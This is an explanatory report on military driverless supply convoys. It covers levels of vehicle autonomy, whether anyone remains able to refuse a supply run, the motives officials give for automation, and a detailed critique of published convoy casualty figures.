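# Why armed forces want driverless supply vehicles, and what changes when no driver can refuse

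## Supply convoys, driverless vehicles and the refusal of orders

A supply convoy is a group of vehicles that travels together, usually under armed escort, to bring fuel, water, food and ammunition to troops. According to a U.S. Army article on the term, a convoy originally had to have an escort, and a column without one was a "train". In the First World War, supply columns behind a fixed front needed no guards, but people still called them convoys. The rear was no longer safe in later wars. In South Vietnam, an American transport group sent the first armed "gun trucks" along with its cargo, and by 2008 roadside bombs made almost any supply road in Afghanistan dangerous.

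The United States and Britain, among others, are developing supply vehicles with nobody aboard. These are called unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), whether a person drives them remotely or software does. Why do armed forces want them, and does the evidence support their reasons? What is lost when there is no driver in the cab who could refuse the trip, and who is responsible for the outcome?

### One fuel run

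In December 2008 a convoy of 60 vehicles left a base in southeastern Afghanistan with fuel for Combat Outpost Kushmand, in Paktika province. Stars and Stripes (2008), the American military newspaper, reported on the trip. Engineers of the Kentucky Army National Guard went first to look for bombs, and their captain, John Barger, commanded the column. The lead vehicle was a Husky, a single-seat mine-clearing machine that the soldiers nicknamed "the Purple Heart box" after the medal for the wounded. Its driver, Corporal Dusty Hall, had survived an explosion in July and was back in front. Behind came armoured American trucks and a long line of fuel tankers driven by Afghan civilians. A supply officer said that a tanker driver who got hit was "basically driving around in a big bomb", and that the drivers also had to fear that the Taliban would kidnap or kill them or their families.

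The column stretched for three miles. On the first day the engineers found a bomb, which delayed the convoy by two hours. On the third day, as night and rain fell, the convoy came to a broad dry river bed across its route. The infantry company at the nearest outpost advised against crossing in the mud. But the convoy had orders to push through, Kushmand badly needed the fuel, and there was no way around. Most of the Afghan trucks got stuck, and so did some of the American vehicles that tried to pull them out. The crossing took three hours. The convoy reached Kushmand after a 17-hour day in which it covered 20 miles.

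In a war with a front line, the same journey has more distinct stages. In *The Future is now at JRTC*, Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton (2021) describe how US Army trucks haul supplies from a port to a division's support area, then forward to the brigade's, and finally to supply command posts that may be only one to four kilometres behind the fighting. The last mile is the stretch from the last point that ordinary trucks can reach to the forward positions. The British defence ministry's definition, which Think Defence (2017) quotes, gives it no fixed length and allows up to 30 km. In one ministry scenario, set out in the British government's *Annex A* (2017), an infantry vehicle has broken down and needs a spare part and some fuel from a logistics vehicle 30 km to the rear. In another, a platoon under fire needs about 50 kg of ammunition within six minutes, while its reinforcements, less than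 2 km away, need at least twenty minutes to arrive.

Protecting a convoy takes many people. The US Marine Corps' *Convoy Operations Handbook* (2001) divides a convoy into transport, escort, support and command elements, and estimates that one escort vehicle can protect five to ten others. Henry (2018), in *Autonomous transportation*, describes a US Army escort team as four vehicles, each with a driver, a commander and a gunner, for a total of twelve soldiers in addition to the truck crews. The Marine handbook also requires a movement control centre to clear the route before the convoy leaves, so someone who is not travelling with it has already agreed to the trip.

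The handbook treats ambushes and roadblocks as the gravest threats to a convoy. *US convoy ambushed, battles insurgents for 9 hours* (Freeburg, 2009), written for the Army, reconstructs an ambush in southern Afghanistan in July 2009. An Afghan soldier at a checkpoint warned a 22-vehicle convoy of fighting ahead. The Americans questioned him through an interpreter, and their helicopters scouted the hillside without finding the enemy. "We all agreed to continue the mission, because that was our mission," one gunner recalled. Bombs then struck a cargo truck and two wreckers at the rear. At a bend where mountains hemmed in the road, an explosion threw the lead gun truck about 15 feet. The kill zone, the stretch of road the attackers could fire on, was two miles long, and gun trucks escorted cargo trucks through it for much of the nine-hour battle. When wrecks narrowed the road, drivers had to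 climb down one at a time and unhitch their trailers. Six soldiers needed evacuation, but nobody in the convoy died.

Besides steering, the crews on that road considered a warning and decided to go on, and they did manual work under fire that no self-steering kit does. Anyone planning to remove the crews has to specify who will make such decisions and do the manual work.

### Ways of taking people out of the vehicles

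Autonomy here means that the vehicle's software chooses its path and speed without a person steering. Henry divides the task into four parts: the system plots a route, usually by satellite positioning; senses its surroundings through cameras and other sensors; predicts where nearby objects will move; and controls the vehicle's track accordingly. Armed forces can use more or less of this autonomy, and their choice determines how many people stay on the road.

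The smallest change leaves one soldier in every cab. *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020), which reports on a study by the research organisation RAND for the Army, calls this arrangement "minimally manned". Each truck steers itself behind the one in front, while the soldier watches the road and the instruments and takes the wheel when the software cannot handle the situation. RAND estimated that this arrangement would put 28 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice.

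Leader-follower systems go further by having unmanned trucks follow a crewed lead truck. In the system that Johnson and colleagues describe, two soldiers in the lead vehicle control four unmanned trucks, and the Army's goal was for three soldiers to lead nine. *Autonomous Convoys* (Perry, 2021), a paper for the Canadian Forces College, explains the usual technique. The lead vehicle "drops" satellite-positioning waypoints at regular intervals, and the followers drive from one to the next, using radar and laser ranging to keep their spacing. If the positioning signal disappears, a follower will probably stop. Convoys carry jammers to block the radio signals that set off bombs, and Perry adds that this friendly jamming may disable the trucks by accident. A follower that uses a camera to track the apparent size of the truck ahead avoids this problem, but it can lose sight of that truck in dust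 or smoke.

RAND's lead author, Shawn McKay, pointed out that when one truck halts at an obstacle its software cannot handle, the whole convoy becomes vulnerable. Under leader-follower, Perry notes, a soldier must then get out of an armoured escort vehicle, walk to the truck and drive it by hand. That is one reason RAND recommended keeping a person in each cab as an interim step, even though leader-follower would cut the number of soldiers at risk by 37 percent. Johnson and colleagues expected six truck companies to have the equipment soon, but the defence magazine FW-MAG reports that the programme had closed by 2023 without giving the Army a usable capability.

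Teleoperation means driving a vehicle remotely over a radio or satellite link, sometimes from a short distance away. In a joint American and British demonstration that the U.S. Army described, soldiers in a Humvee controlled a small supply vehicle, partly by driving it remotely and partly by giving it waypoints to follow. An operator in a Humvee near the front is still in danger.

In a fully autonomous convoy, nobody rides in the trucks. The convoy is monitored from a control station, and a remote operator takes over if the software cannot handle a situation. RAND estimated that this would put 78 percent fewer soldiers at risk, but judged in 2020 that the technology did not yet exist.

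That judgement is six years old, and the US Army is now buying equipment that combines these arrangements. SamSearch's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026), a copy of an Army contracting notice, describes a single system that can follow other trucks in formation, accept remote control by a soldier and drive pre-planned routes by itself. A truck could presumably switch modes during a trip. The supplier is Carnegie Robotics, and Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks* gives mid-fiscal 2027 as the target for prototypes to reach a unit.

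The Army has a separate programme for the last mile. In August 2026 it chose six companies to build vehicles that carry supplies forward and bring casualties back, and each company will deliver four prototypes (*Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program*, Breaking Defense, 2026). *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026), the Army's own announcement, mentions autonomous control beyond the operator's line of sight and an assessment with a unit scheduled for early 2027. The contracts and prototypes show what the Army wants but are weak evidence of how the vehicles will behave in an ambush.

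### Three grounds for refusing an order

Refusal means declining to carry out an order, whatever the reason. A driver might refuse because the order is unlawful, such as an order to run down civilians blocking the road. He might refuse because the trip is likely to kill him. Or he might refuse because the trip will harm other people or cannot succeed as planned, for example because a burning tanker would set fire to a village, the fuel is bad, or the river bed is impassable.

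Military law generally protects soldiers who refuse an order only if the order is unlawful. It requires them to refuse if the order is manifestly unlawful, meaning that an ordinary person would recognize it as illegal. An order that is merely dangerous or foolish is usually still lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it risks punishment. But soldiers who refuse supply runs mostly do so because of danger and bad planning. In 2004, 18 American reservists in Iraq refused to take fuel to Taji. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (2004) reported that they called the mission flawed and too dangerous. The Christian Science Monitor's *Defiance in Iraq* quoted a senior Army lawyer who said the order did not "even come close to being an illegal order".

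The line between a bad order and an illegal one is less clear than the lawyer's remark suggests. Cole (2004), in *Is Bush Shortchanging Our Troops*, quoted a commentator who thought the same order was illegal because it allegedly meant delivering contaminated fuel without combat support, which would breach standing orders on protecting the force. On that argument, a plan can be bad enough to be unlawful. But the argument requires the order to have broken a specific rule, so a driver's belief that the plan is terrible is not enough.

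A refusal on grounds of danger or bad planning is not always right either. Few of the soldiers on the way to Kushmand believed they would get through the mud, and the infantry had advised them not to try, so they had good reason to stop. They went anyway, and the outpost got its fuel. If they had refused, they would have avoided a miserable night but left other soldiers short of fuel they badly needed. The value of having a person aboard who can refuse therefore depends on how often that person is right, and on whether anybody listens to the objection before it becomes disobedience.

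### Who can still refuse

A driverless convoy still needs a dispatcher, who clears the trip and sends the vehicles, and a loader, who fills them. The table shows who could refuse under each arrangement. It is an inference from where RAND and Perry place people, since Perry's paper does not discuss refusal and RAND's announcement is about soldiers' safety.

| Arrangement | Driver | Lead crew | Remote operator | Dispatcher | Loader |
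|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew in every truck | Yes, in each truck | Yes | None | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring driver in a self-steering truck | Yes, in each truck | Yes | None | Yes | Yes |
| Leader-follower | None in the followers; a stand-by driver can decline to rescue a stalled truck | Yes, for all the trucks behind | None | Yes | Yes |
| Teleoperation | None | None, unless the operator rides in a crewed vehicle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
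| Full autonomy | None | None | Only when watching or called on to take over | Yes | Yes, while people do the loading |

A "yes" means only that the person could decline, not that the law would protect them or that they would know enough to object. How much they would know varies a good deal between arrangements. A loader may notice water in the fuel but never sees the road. A dispatcher may have the latest intelligence about bombs but not know how deep the mud is. A remote operator sees only what the cameras show, and only while the link holds. Under leader-follower, the lead crew still sees the route directly, and of all the people left in the system it is closest to the old driver's position.

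Leader-follower would also reduce the number of people who might object. A squad of ten trucks with two soldiers in each has twenty such people, but under the Army's goal for leader-follower it would have three. A commander can replace three people more easily than twenty, but if no replacements are at hand, their refusal stops nine loaded trucks at once. Loading may eventually be automated too. An official linked to one company in a British last-mile programme told Janes, the defence publisher, that soldiers would request supplies on a tablet and that loading "at present" still required a human.

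Taking the driver out of the cab removes the fear of dying there, but the lead crew, the stand-by driver who walks to a stalled truck and the escorts stuck beside it still have reason to be afraid. Only an operator far from the road is free of that fear, and even that operator still has the other reasons to refuse. If the tankers bound for Kushmand had been driverless, the river bed would have been just as deep in mud and the infantry's advice just as sound, and a remote operator could have objected that the plan would lose the fuel. An order to drive into a crowd is unlawful whether the person receiving it is at a control station or at the wheel. Remote operators may be less motivated to act on such reasons, because a driver who expects to die on a badly planned trip has a strong motive to examine the plan. Evidence is needed to establish whether distance makes operators examine plans less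 carefully or helps them think more clearly.

People who never see the trip also take over some of the driver's decisions. Under the Marine handbook, vehicles caught in an open kill zone should keep moving. Perry observes that self-driving software would have to distinguish an ambush, where it should push through an obstacle, from ordinary traffic, where it should stop for one. Whoever writes and approves that rule decides in advance when the truck should stop, a decision drivers used to make on the spot, perhaps with civilians in front of them.

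Henry asked in 2018 whether the operator or convoy commander who relied on a sensor would be accountable for a mistake, or whether the manufacturer would be. He suggested choosing a lower level of automation so that the operator keeps some of the responsibility. That is reasonable for a monitoring driver, who can see the road and take the wheel, but much harder to defend for a remote operator whom the software alerts only after the truck is in trouble.

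## The reasons armed forces give

### A third of ground combat vehicles by 2015

In 2000 the US Congress passed *Public Law 106–398*, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001. Section 220 made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" to field "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" in the Army so that "by 2015, one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned". It also set a goal for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010.

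The ground goal covered only combat vehicles that the Army would buy through the Future Combat System, a programme to replace its existing fighting vehicles with a networked family of crewed and uncrewed ones, so ordinary supply trucks did not count. Because Congress asked for remotely controlled technology, the Army could have met the goal with a human operator steering every vehicle. Congress wanted a report by the end of January 2001, including cost estimates through 2030, and reserved $100 million for demonstrations with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. It set no penalty for missing the goal and gave no reason for it in the section.

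John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, came up with the idea and gave the reasons for it. In an interview in Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000), he compared almost half a million American deaths in the Second World War with "zero combat deaths in Kosovo", where NATO had fought an air war the year before. He concluded that "this country will never again permit" wars with casualties on the old scale, and that unmanned vehicles should therefore take on the high-risk missions.

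Warner was making a claim about voters as much as about soldiers. A senator could want unmanned vehicles both to keep soldiers alive and to let a government still go to war when the public will not tolerate deaths. Warner's wording leans towards the second, political motive, since he called the country's culture "the driving force" and described it as a demand that nobody get hurt.

He also said that high technology would attract good recruits and might keep some of them in uniform, at a time when technicians were leaving for better-paid civilian jobs. Paul Hoeper, who was in charge of buying the Army's weapons, liked the plan because vehicles with nobody inside would not need tons of armour, and a lighter force could get to a distant war faster.

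Warner chose a numerical target partly to put pressure on the services. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, had told him that the Air Force once resisted stealth technology simply because it belonged to DARPA, and Warner planned to send the new money through DARPA too. He admitted that the deadlines were "a challenge" and said that somebody like him occasionally had to fire a shotgun "into the heavens" to get attention. In a press release that May, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2000) announced that it had added $246.3 million for the initiative, which it linked to the lessons of Kosovo.

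According to *Senators Love Robots* (2006), an article on Military.com, nobody expected the goal to be met literally. By 2006 the committee had gone further in its version of the 2007 defence bill, which required the Pentagon to prefer unmanned systems. Before developing any new manned system, the Pentagon would also have to certify that an unmanned one could not meet the requirements.

The Army missed the 2015 goal by a wide margin. *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes much of the failure. The Future Combat System had included a robotic transport vehicle, the nearest thing in the programme to an unmanned supply truck, and the Army cancelled it in 2009. In 2011 the Army cancelled the navigation system that was supposed to let its robots drive themselves. By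 then about 90 percent of the hardware and 75 percent of the software was complete, but the unfinished software covered some of the hardest tasks, such as driving at higher speeds and safely following a soldier on foot. The Army expected to free about $2.5 billion over five years by dropping the navigation system and the robot that was to carry it.

GAO also found that the Pentagon had never formally confirmed that the forces needed such a vehicle. Battlefield commanders had sent urgent requests for robots to deal with roadside bombs, but even those requests ranked too low against other needs, partly because the bomb-detecting sensors were immature.

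The Army may have cared about casualties and still made these choices. A team of its robotics experts had compared the navigation system with six military and commercial alternatives and found nothing unique in its basic driving, so the Army could reasonably hope to get the same thing elsewhere. The team took ten days and ran no field trials. Heidi Shyu, then the Army's acquisition chief, gave a simpler explanation in Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*. She said the target had been "pretty aggressive" and had proved too expensive and technically difficult. Still, the Army had troops on Afghan roads when it made these choices. Everyone endorsed saving lives as a reason for driverless vehicles, but it was not enough to win funding over other priorities.

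### An Army officer's case for driverless trucks

Henry, the logistics officer who asked who would be accountable for a sensor's mistake, also published a long list of reasons for automating supply trucks. He was a captain in the New Hampshire National Guard writing in an Army magazine in 2018, so the list reflects what he thought would persuade his colleagues, not Army policy.

Henry begins with safety, citing a senior Pentagon official's claim that 52 percent of battlefield casualties occur during supply deliveries. Some of those casualties come from collisions, and Henry adds that driver error causes up to 90 percent of vehicle accidents. We cannot infer from that figure how many accidents automation would prevent, because software also makes mistakes, including some that a human driver would not make. Henry also worries that soldiers who feel safer may become less vigilant.

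Henry argues that automated trucks could also run 24 hours a day, with soldiers resting while the convoy moves. Units at the front could then receive supplies more often and more predictably, and would need to carry less.

On manpower, Henry focuses mainly on convoy escorts. The Army could send fewer escort teams, or link unmanned escort vehicles to manned ones. It had also been hiring companies to help guard its convoys, which costs money and makes some people uneasy about private firms doing military work. Henry thinks automation could ease both problems. But he concedes that the Army would need highly skilled mechanics for the new equipment and would have to train operators across the force to maintain it. The Army might therefore need fewer drivers and guards but more of the technicians Warner said it was struggling to keep.

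The cost argument is the weakest part of the article. Henry suggests that automated trucks could "possibly" cut fuel costs by as much as 40 percent through better routes and more efficient driving, but he does not show how he arrived at the number or compare the savings with the price of the equipment. A truck would have to save a lot of fuel to cover that price. GAO reported that the navigation systems the Army cancelled were expected to cost about $250,000 each to produce, partly because the Army wanted them hardened for combat.

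The calculation changes if a driverless truck saves a soldier's pay and upkeep. An essay in Strange Horizons, a science-fiction magazine, mentions a Pentagon study that put the average lifetime cost of a soldier at about $4 million. That is sixteen times the cost of the navigation system, but the comparison overstates the saving, because a driver also loads, repairs and guards the truck, and the Army would still have to pay somebody to do that. The essay also notes that the New York Times had asked whether cost mattered more than saving lives, and quotes the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks, who called protecting soldiers "a moral issue" and added that "cost comes in".

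### Ukraine's goal of 100 percent

Ukraine's government has set a much larger goal in the middle of a war. In April 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote on Facebook after meeting manufacturers of ground robots that "100% of frontline logistics should be performed by robotic systems". Military Times (2026) reported that his ministry would contract for 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year and had begun signing contracts for 2027, to give manufacturers steadier work. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Defense Ministry to contract 25,000 ground robotic systems in H1 2026* (2026) adds that the procurement agency had already signed 19 contracts worth 11 billion hryvnia, roughly $260 million. The ministry had also unblocked purchases that a tax change was holding up. Ukrainian soldiers were already using the kind of machines Fedorov was ordering, while the robots Congress wanted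 did not exist when it set its target.

Neither report of his post gives a deadline for reaching 100 percent or defines frontline logistics. Earlier in the year, the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 7,000 missions in January* (2026) had stated the more cautious aim of moving frontline logistics to ground robots "to the greatest extent possible". A unit that sends soldiers out with water because the radio link has failed could still meet the ministry's aim, but would miss the minister's 100 percent target. That target is probably best read as a statement of direction and a signal to manufacturers that demand will last.

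The ministry says the robots reduce risk to soldiers and make units more effective. Fedorov described them entering places "where deploying personnel would create additional risk". President Volodymyr Zelenskyy called the effort "high technology protecting the highest value — human life", and said that more than 22,000 unmanned missions in three months had spared the same number of soldiers from the most dangerous work. That count of soldiers is probably too high, since one soldier could have made many of those trips.

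Neither man mentions a shortage of soldiers in these statements, although any army in the fifth year of a full-scale war has reason to worry about one. Nor do they argue for dispersal, splitting supplies into many small loads so that one drone cannot destroy a truckload. The ministry speaks more generally of enemy fire and high-risk areas. Its robots would suit dispersal. The Bizon-L, which Ukraine cleared for use within days of Fedorov's post, carries 300 kg and has a range of 50 km. But the robots may be small because small ones are easier to build and hide, so their size is poor evidence that dispersal is the motive.

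The British defence ministry's 2017 scenarios for the last mile suggest another reason, speed. When a platoon under fire needs ammunition within minutes, a soldier carrying it forward might arrive too late, even if he was willing to go and sure to survive.

### Which reasons require an empty vehicle

Some of these reasons are arguments for better driving, which a self-steering truck would provide even with a soldier in the cab. The right-hand column of the table gives this report's judgement of what each reason implies; the officials did not discuss it.

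| Reason | Who gave it | Does it require an empty vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer casualties | Warner in Government Executive; Henry; Ukraine's Ministry of Defence | Yes, to protect the crew completely |
| Lower political cost of losses | Warner | Yes, for the same reason |
| Lighter vehicles | Hoeper in Government Executive | Yes |
| Fewer drivers and escorts | Henry, mainly about escorts | Yes, in at least some vehicles |
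| Round-the-clock driving | Henry | Not if soldiers can rest on board |
| Fewer accidents | Henry | No |
| Lower fuel costs | Henry | No |
| More frequent or faster deliveries | Henry; implied by the British scenarios | Sometimes, if a crew would be too slow or the risk too high |
| Recruits who want technical skills | Warner | No |

Henry imagines convoys driving around the clock while soldiers rest on the way, which means the soldiers must be in the vehicles. But the soldiers in RAND's "minimally manned" convoy have to supervise the software, which they cannot do while asleep. They could sleep only once the software no longer needed supervision, and by then the Army would have little reason to send them at all.

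Casualties and the political damage they cause are the strongest reasons for taking the driver out of the vehicle, but they don't justify removing human control. A soldier who drives the truck from a bunker far behind the front is already protected from the dangers of the road and can still refuse the trip. Taking away the controls would not make that soldier any safer.

An army that wants to use fewer drivers, as well as protect them, will ask one operator to oversee several trucks, and will then want software that seldom needs the operator. Each step leaves fewer people who could object and gives each of them less time to notice that something is wrong. So if refusal disappears from supply work, the cause is more likely to be the effort to save manpower than the effort to protect drivers, and it could happen without anyone having thought about refusal.

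### Is obedience a motive?

The nearest thing to an official argument that robots are useful because they obey is a 2005 remark by Gordon Johnson of US Joint Forces Command. He spoke to the New York Times for an article on robot soldiers, and *Real Robots fighting our wars?*, a post on a fan website by Razorclaw0000 (2005), copied out his words. Johnson said that robots do not get hungry. "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." He added that they do not care if the soldier next to them has just been shot, and that they would do a better job than humans.

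Johnson was praising reliability under fire, and he did not mention refusal in the words quoted. Refusing an order is different from forgetting one. His remark about fear is more relevant, because fear for one's life is a common reason for refusing a supply run, and a machine that cannot be afraid will never refuse for that reason. The 18 reservists had refused to take fuel to Taji only a few months earlier. Johnson could have used their refusal to argue that robots would have made the trip, but he did not do so in the quotation.

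Johnson was also talking mainly about fighting. The Kurzweil Library's article summary, *A New Model Army Soldier Rolls Closer to Battle* (2005), does include hauling munitions among the jobs the Pentagon intended for robots, but that is not enough to treat his remark as the reason for automating trucks.

Other military remarks from the period concern upkeep. In the Los Angeles Times article *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, published a month before Johnson's interview appeared, officials compared a small armed robot favourably with soldiers because it needed no training, food or clothing. *The Increasing Role of Robots in National Security*, an article about work at US Southern Command, describes robots as able to work for long periods without getting tired or hungry, while people stay out of harm's way. An army could value these advantages and still want its human operators to speak up.

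There is therefore little evidence that armed forces want driverless vehicles in order to get rid of refusal. The only evidence is one man's remark, more than twenty years old, about robots meant mostly for combat. The other statements do not mention obedience, but that does not prove much either, because officials have good reason to leave it out. Soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, so an official who praised a machine for being unable to refuse would be praising the loss of a legal safeguard. Saving soldiers' lives is far easier to defend in public, and officials would probably put it first even if they had other motives.

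Public documents show what an institution will pay for more clearly than they show why. The 2001 act shows what Congress would vote for, the cancellations of 2009 and 2011 show what the Army would give up when money was short, and Ukraine's contracts show that Fedorov meant at least part of what he wrote. None of these records shows which motive would have been enough on its own. Warner cited both voters' intolerance of casualties and the need for recruits in a single interview, which doesn't show whether he would have pressed for the goal with only one of those reasons.

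Technical requirements would be a better place to look for signs that an army wants to prevent refusal. Someone has to specify whether a remote operator may stop a truck without permission, and whether headquarters can override the operator and restart it. If an army insisted on that override and gave the operator no way to contest it, that would be much stronger evidence than a remark about fear. It would not be conclusive, since headquarters might want the same override in case the enemy captured the control station or killed the operator.

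## Casualties on supply convoys

The strongest reason to remove drivers from supply vehicles is to save their lives, and how strong it is depends on how many people are killed or wounded on supply convoys. The most widely repeated figure is that the US Army in Afghanistan had one casualty for every 24 fuel convoys. It comes from *Sustain the Mission Project* (Eady, Siegel and colleagues, 2009), a contractors' report for the Army Environmental Policy Institute. In the report, a casualty is a soldier or civilian killed or wounded.

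### One casualty for every 24 fuel convoys

The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which studies the Army's experience in operations, gave the contractors its count of casualties on resupply convoys for each fiscal year.

| | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 531 | 994 | 618 | 452 | 263 | 2,858 |
| Afghanistan | 5 | 11 | 33 | 64 | 75 | 188 |

These casualty figures cover every kind of cargo. Eady and colleagues calculated fuel's share using an Army estimate that fuel made up half of what convoys carried by volume, drinking water 20 percent and everything else 30 percent. They therefore attributed 38 of Afghanistan's 75 casualties in 2007 to fuel, rounding up from 37.5.

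They then estimated the number of fuel convoys from the amount of fuel, because the Army did not report a count. The Army had bought 87,731,302 gallons for Afghanistan that year, and they assumed that a typical convoy of 16 supply trucks held 97,818 gallons, which gives 897 convoys. Thirty-eight casualties over 897 convoys is a casualty factor, or estimated number of casualties per supply convoy, of 0.042. That is about one casualty for every 24 convoys. The factor for fuel in Iraq was 0.026, or about one for every 39 convoys. For water, it was 0.034 in Afghanistan and 0.016 in Iraq.

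The convoy in the scenario also has four gun trucks with four soldiers each, and a gunman in every supply truck. Assuming one driver per supply truck, the convoy carries 48 people. The published casualty factor gives each of them about one chance in 1,150 of being killed or wounded on a given trip, and about an 8 percent chance over a hundred trips. That average is little help to a driver deciding whether to refuse a particular trip, because the driver needs to know the risk on that road that day.

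### Convoys that nobody counted

The convoy capacity of 97,818 gallons describes Iraq. It matches the average for convoys on the four legs of a supply route from Kuwait to a brigade in Iraq, weighted by leg length. Trucks carry 8,000 gallons each on the first leg and 2,500 on the last. The study had no Afghan scenario, so it used the Iraqi convoys for Afghanistan too.

They also assumed that every truck was full and that each gallon made one convoy trip. But in their Iraqi scenario, a gallon bound for a brigade travels on four successive convoys. The table shows how the Afghan factor changes with these assumptions if casualties stay at 38. The rows after the first are new calculations, not figures from the 2009 report.

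| Assumption | Fuel convoys in 2007 | Convoys per casualty |
|---|---|---|
| As published: 16 full trucks, one trip per gallon | 897 | 24 |
| Trucks half full | 1,794 | 47 |
| 32 full trucks in each convoy | 448 | 12 |
| 16 full trucks, four successive trips as in Iraq | about 5,070 | about 133 |

Convoys could be larger than the assumed 20 vehicles, since the one that took fuel to Kushmand had 60. The four-trip row is probably too high for Afghanistan, because not all fuel went on to the most remote units.

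A convoy count would settle much of this, but the only one available is weak. StrategyPage's *Logistics* (2005), a short item on a military news website, reports about 170 supply convoys a day in Iraq, averaging a dozen vehicles each, but gives no source. That would be about 62,000 convoys a year, against the 8,420 fuel and water convoys that Eady and colleagues estimated for 2007. The two totals differ in year, cargo and convoy size, but it is hard to explain a gap of more than seven to one by those differences alone. Counting every leg of the journey closes much of the gap, because fuel alone would then need about 80 convoys a day in Iraq. If the figure of 170 is right, there was about one casualty for every 100 convoys of all kinds in 2005, when casualties totalled 618.

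StrategyPage also reports nearly 10,000 tons of water a day and just over 2,800 tons of fuel, whereas the Army's estimate had much more fuel than water. That is about 60 litres of water per soldier a day, far more than anyone drinks, so it presumably included water for washing. The disagreement still matters, because the number of casualties attributed to fuel depends on fuel's share of the cargo.

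Splitting casualties by volume is doubtful because it treats a tanker as no more dangerous than a truck of bottled water. *Integrating Operational Energy Implications into System-Level Combat Effects Modeling* (Daehner, Matsumura and colleagues, 2015) describes a RAND combat simulation in which fuel trucks were the most vulnerable vehicles in a supply convoy. If the same was true in Afghanistan, fuel accounted for more than half of the casualties and the factor is too low.

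The single factor also combines killed and wounded. The plan was to derive separate factors for each, and for soldiers and civilians, but the results give only the combined number. Among American troops in Iraq, about nine were wounded for each one killed by hostile action. If the same ratio applied on Afghan fuel runs, one casualty in 24 convoys would mean about one death in 240 convoys.

Army Technology, a trade website, suggested a better measure, casualties per barrel of fuel, and calculated one casualty for every 55,702 barrels (about 2.3 million gallons) in Afghanistan. This avoids guessing the number of convoys but still requires estimating how much fuel they carried. Yearly totals are more useful than casualties per convoy or per barrel for estimating how many casualties automation could prevent, because they don't depend on the number of convoys. The Army counted 338 people killed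 or wounded on resupply in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2007.

### Drivers missing from the count

Even that total is probably too low, because civilians drove many of the trucks. In the Iraqi scenario, contractors supply all the truck crews on the first leg from Kuwait, half on the next two legs, and none on the last, with soldiers driving the rest. Lutz found in *US and Coalition Dead* that foreigners made up most of the contractor workforce between 2003 and 2007 but filed only 14 percent of injury claims. Some may have had safer jobs, but more likely many of their injuries went unreported. Such records tend to miss people like the Afghan tanker drivers on the road to Kushmand.

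The same problem came up in a later dispute over the Army's plan to power bases with small reactors. Army Times' *Mobile nuclear reactors* (2021) reports a critique by Alan Kuperman, an opponent of the plan. He cited Defense Department data showing that casualties per million gallons of fuel delivered fell from five in 2005 to nearly zero by 2013, and argued that the reactors would solve a problem that no longer existed. A reply, Modern War Institute's *The Greatest Risk in Mobile Nuclear Power*, accepts that the fall was real but attributes it to "offloading the risk to local national contractors", which it says would not work in a large ground war. If so, at least part of the fall came from having local contractors drive the trucks.

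The 2005 figure does not fit the 2009 report. Even if all 651 resupply casualties that year had happened on fuel runs, a rate of five casualties per million gallons would mean that the two countries together received only 130 million gallons. Iraq alone received 502 million two years later. The Defense Department must have counted different casualties or different fuel, so the two sets of figures do not form a single trend.

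### A tenth of casualties, or half?

Eady and colleagues cite the Center for Army Lessons Learned as finding that resupply had historically accounted for about 10 to 12 percent of the Army's casualties. Advocates of driverless trucks usually give a much larger share. In spring 2018 Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress that 52 percent of casualties in combat zones involved people delivering food, fuel and other supplies (South China Morning Post, *Move over Tesla*). Henry, the National Guard officer, used this figure in his case for automation. In 2019 Axios' *The Army steps up its pace on self-driving cars* presented "more than half of all battlefield casualties" as fact.

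The fullest version of the claim is in an Army study of mobile nuclear power plants by Vitali, Lamothe and colleagues (2018). They write that about 18,700 of roughly 36,000 American casualties over nine years in Iraq and Afghanistan came from hostile attacks "during land transport missions". That category is much wider than supply, since soldiers also travelled by road to patrol, raid houses and visit village elders, and roadside bombs hit them on those trips too.

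Judging by the counts in the 2009 report, most of the 18,700 casualties were probably not on supply convoys. If the nine years include 2003 to 2007, when the Army recorded 3,046 resupply casualties, the other four years would have to average more than 3,900 to reach 18,700, which is over eleven times the 2007 total. Vitali and colleagues count all American forces, while the 2009 report covers only the Army and its contractors, but Marine casualties cannot plausibly account for a gap of that size.

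The original source of the 52 percent figure is unclear. Vitali and colleagues credit the RAND study by Daehner and colleagues, but that study simulates an armoured brigade attacking a conventional enemy, and its summary gives no count of real casualties in Iraq or Afghanistan. According to Physics Today's *Pentagon's battlefield nuclear reactor plans come under fire*, Pentagon officials repeatedly cited the figure from a RAND study that is not public. The figure may therefore rest on good data that outsiders cannot check. Griffin spoke some months before the Army study appeared, so he must have got the figure from another source.

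Later writers altered the figure further. War on the Rocks, a defence website, published it as a share of casualties in Iraq alone. The lower figures have also been misreported. *Assessing Mobile Nuclear Reactor Usage in the Pacific*, published by the Society of American Military Engineers, says at least 3,000 people were killed or wounded on fuel and water convoys between 2003 and 2007. The 3,046 casualties cover convoys carrying all types of cargo, and by the 2009 report's own split, about 2,130 of them occurred on fuel and water convoys.

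For supply trucks, 10 to 12 percent is the better estimate because it comes with yearly counts of supply trips. The 52 percent figure would be relevant only to a plan to automate nearly all military road travel, including patrols. Neither figure would apply to a war in which drones target individual vehicles, as they do in Ukraine.

### Using less fuel

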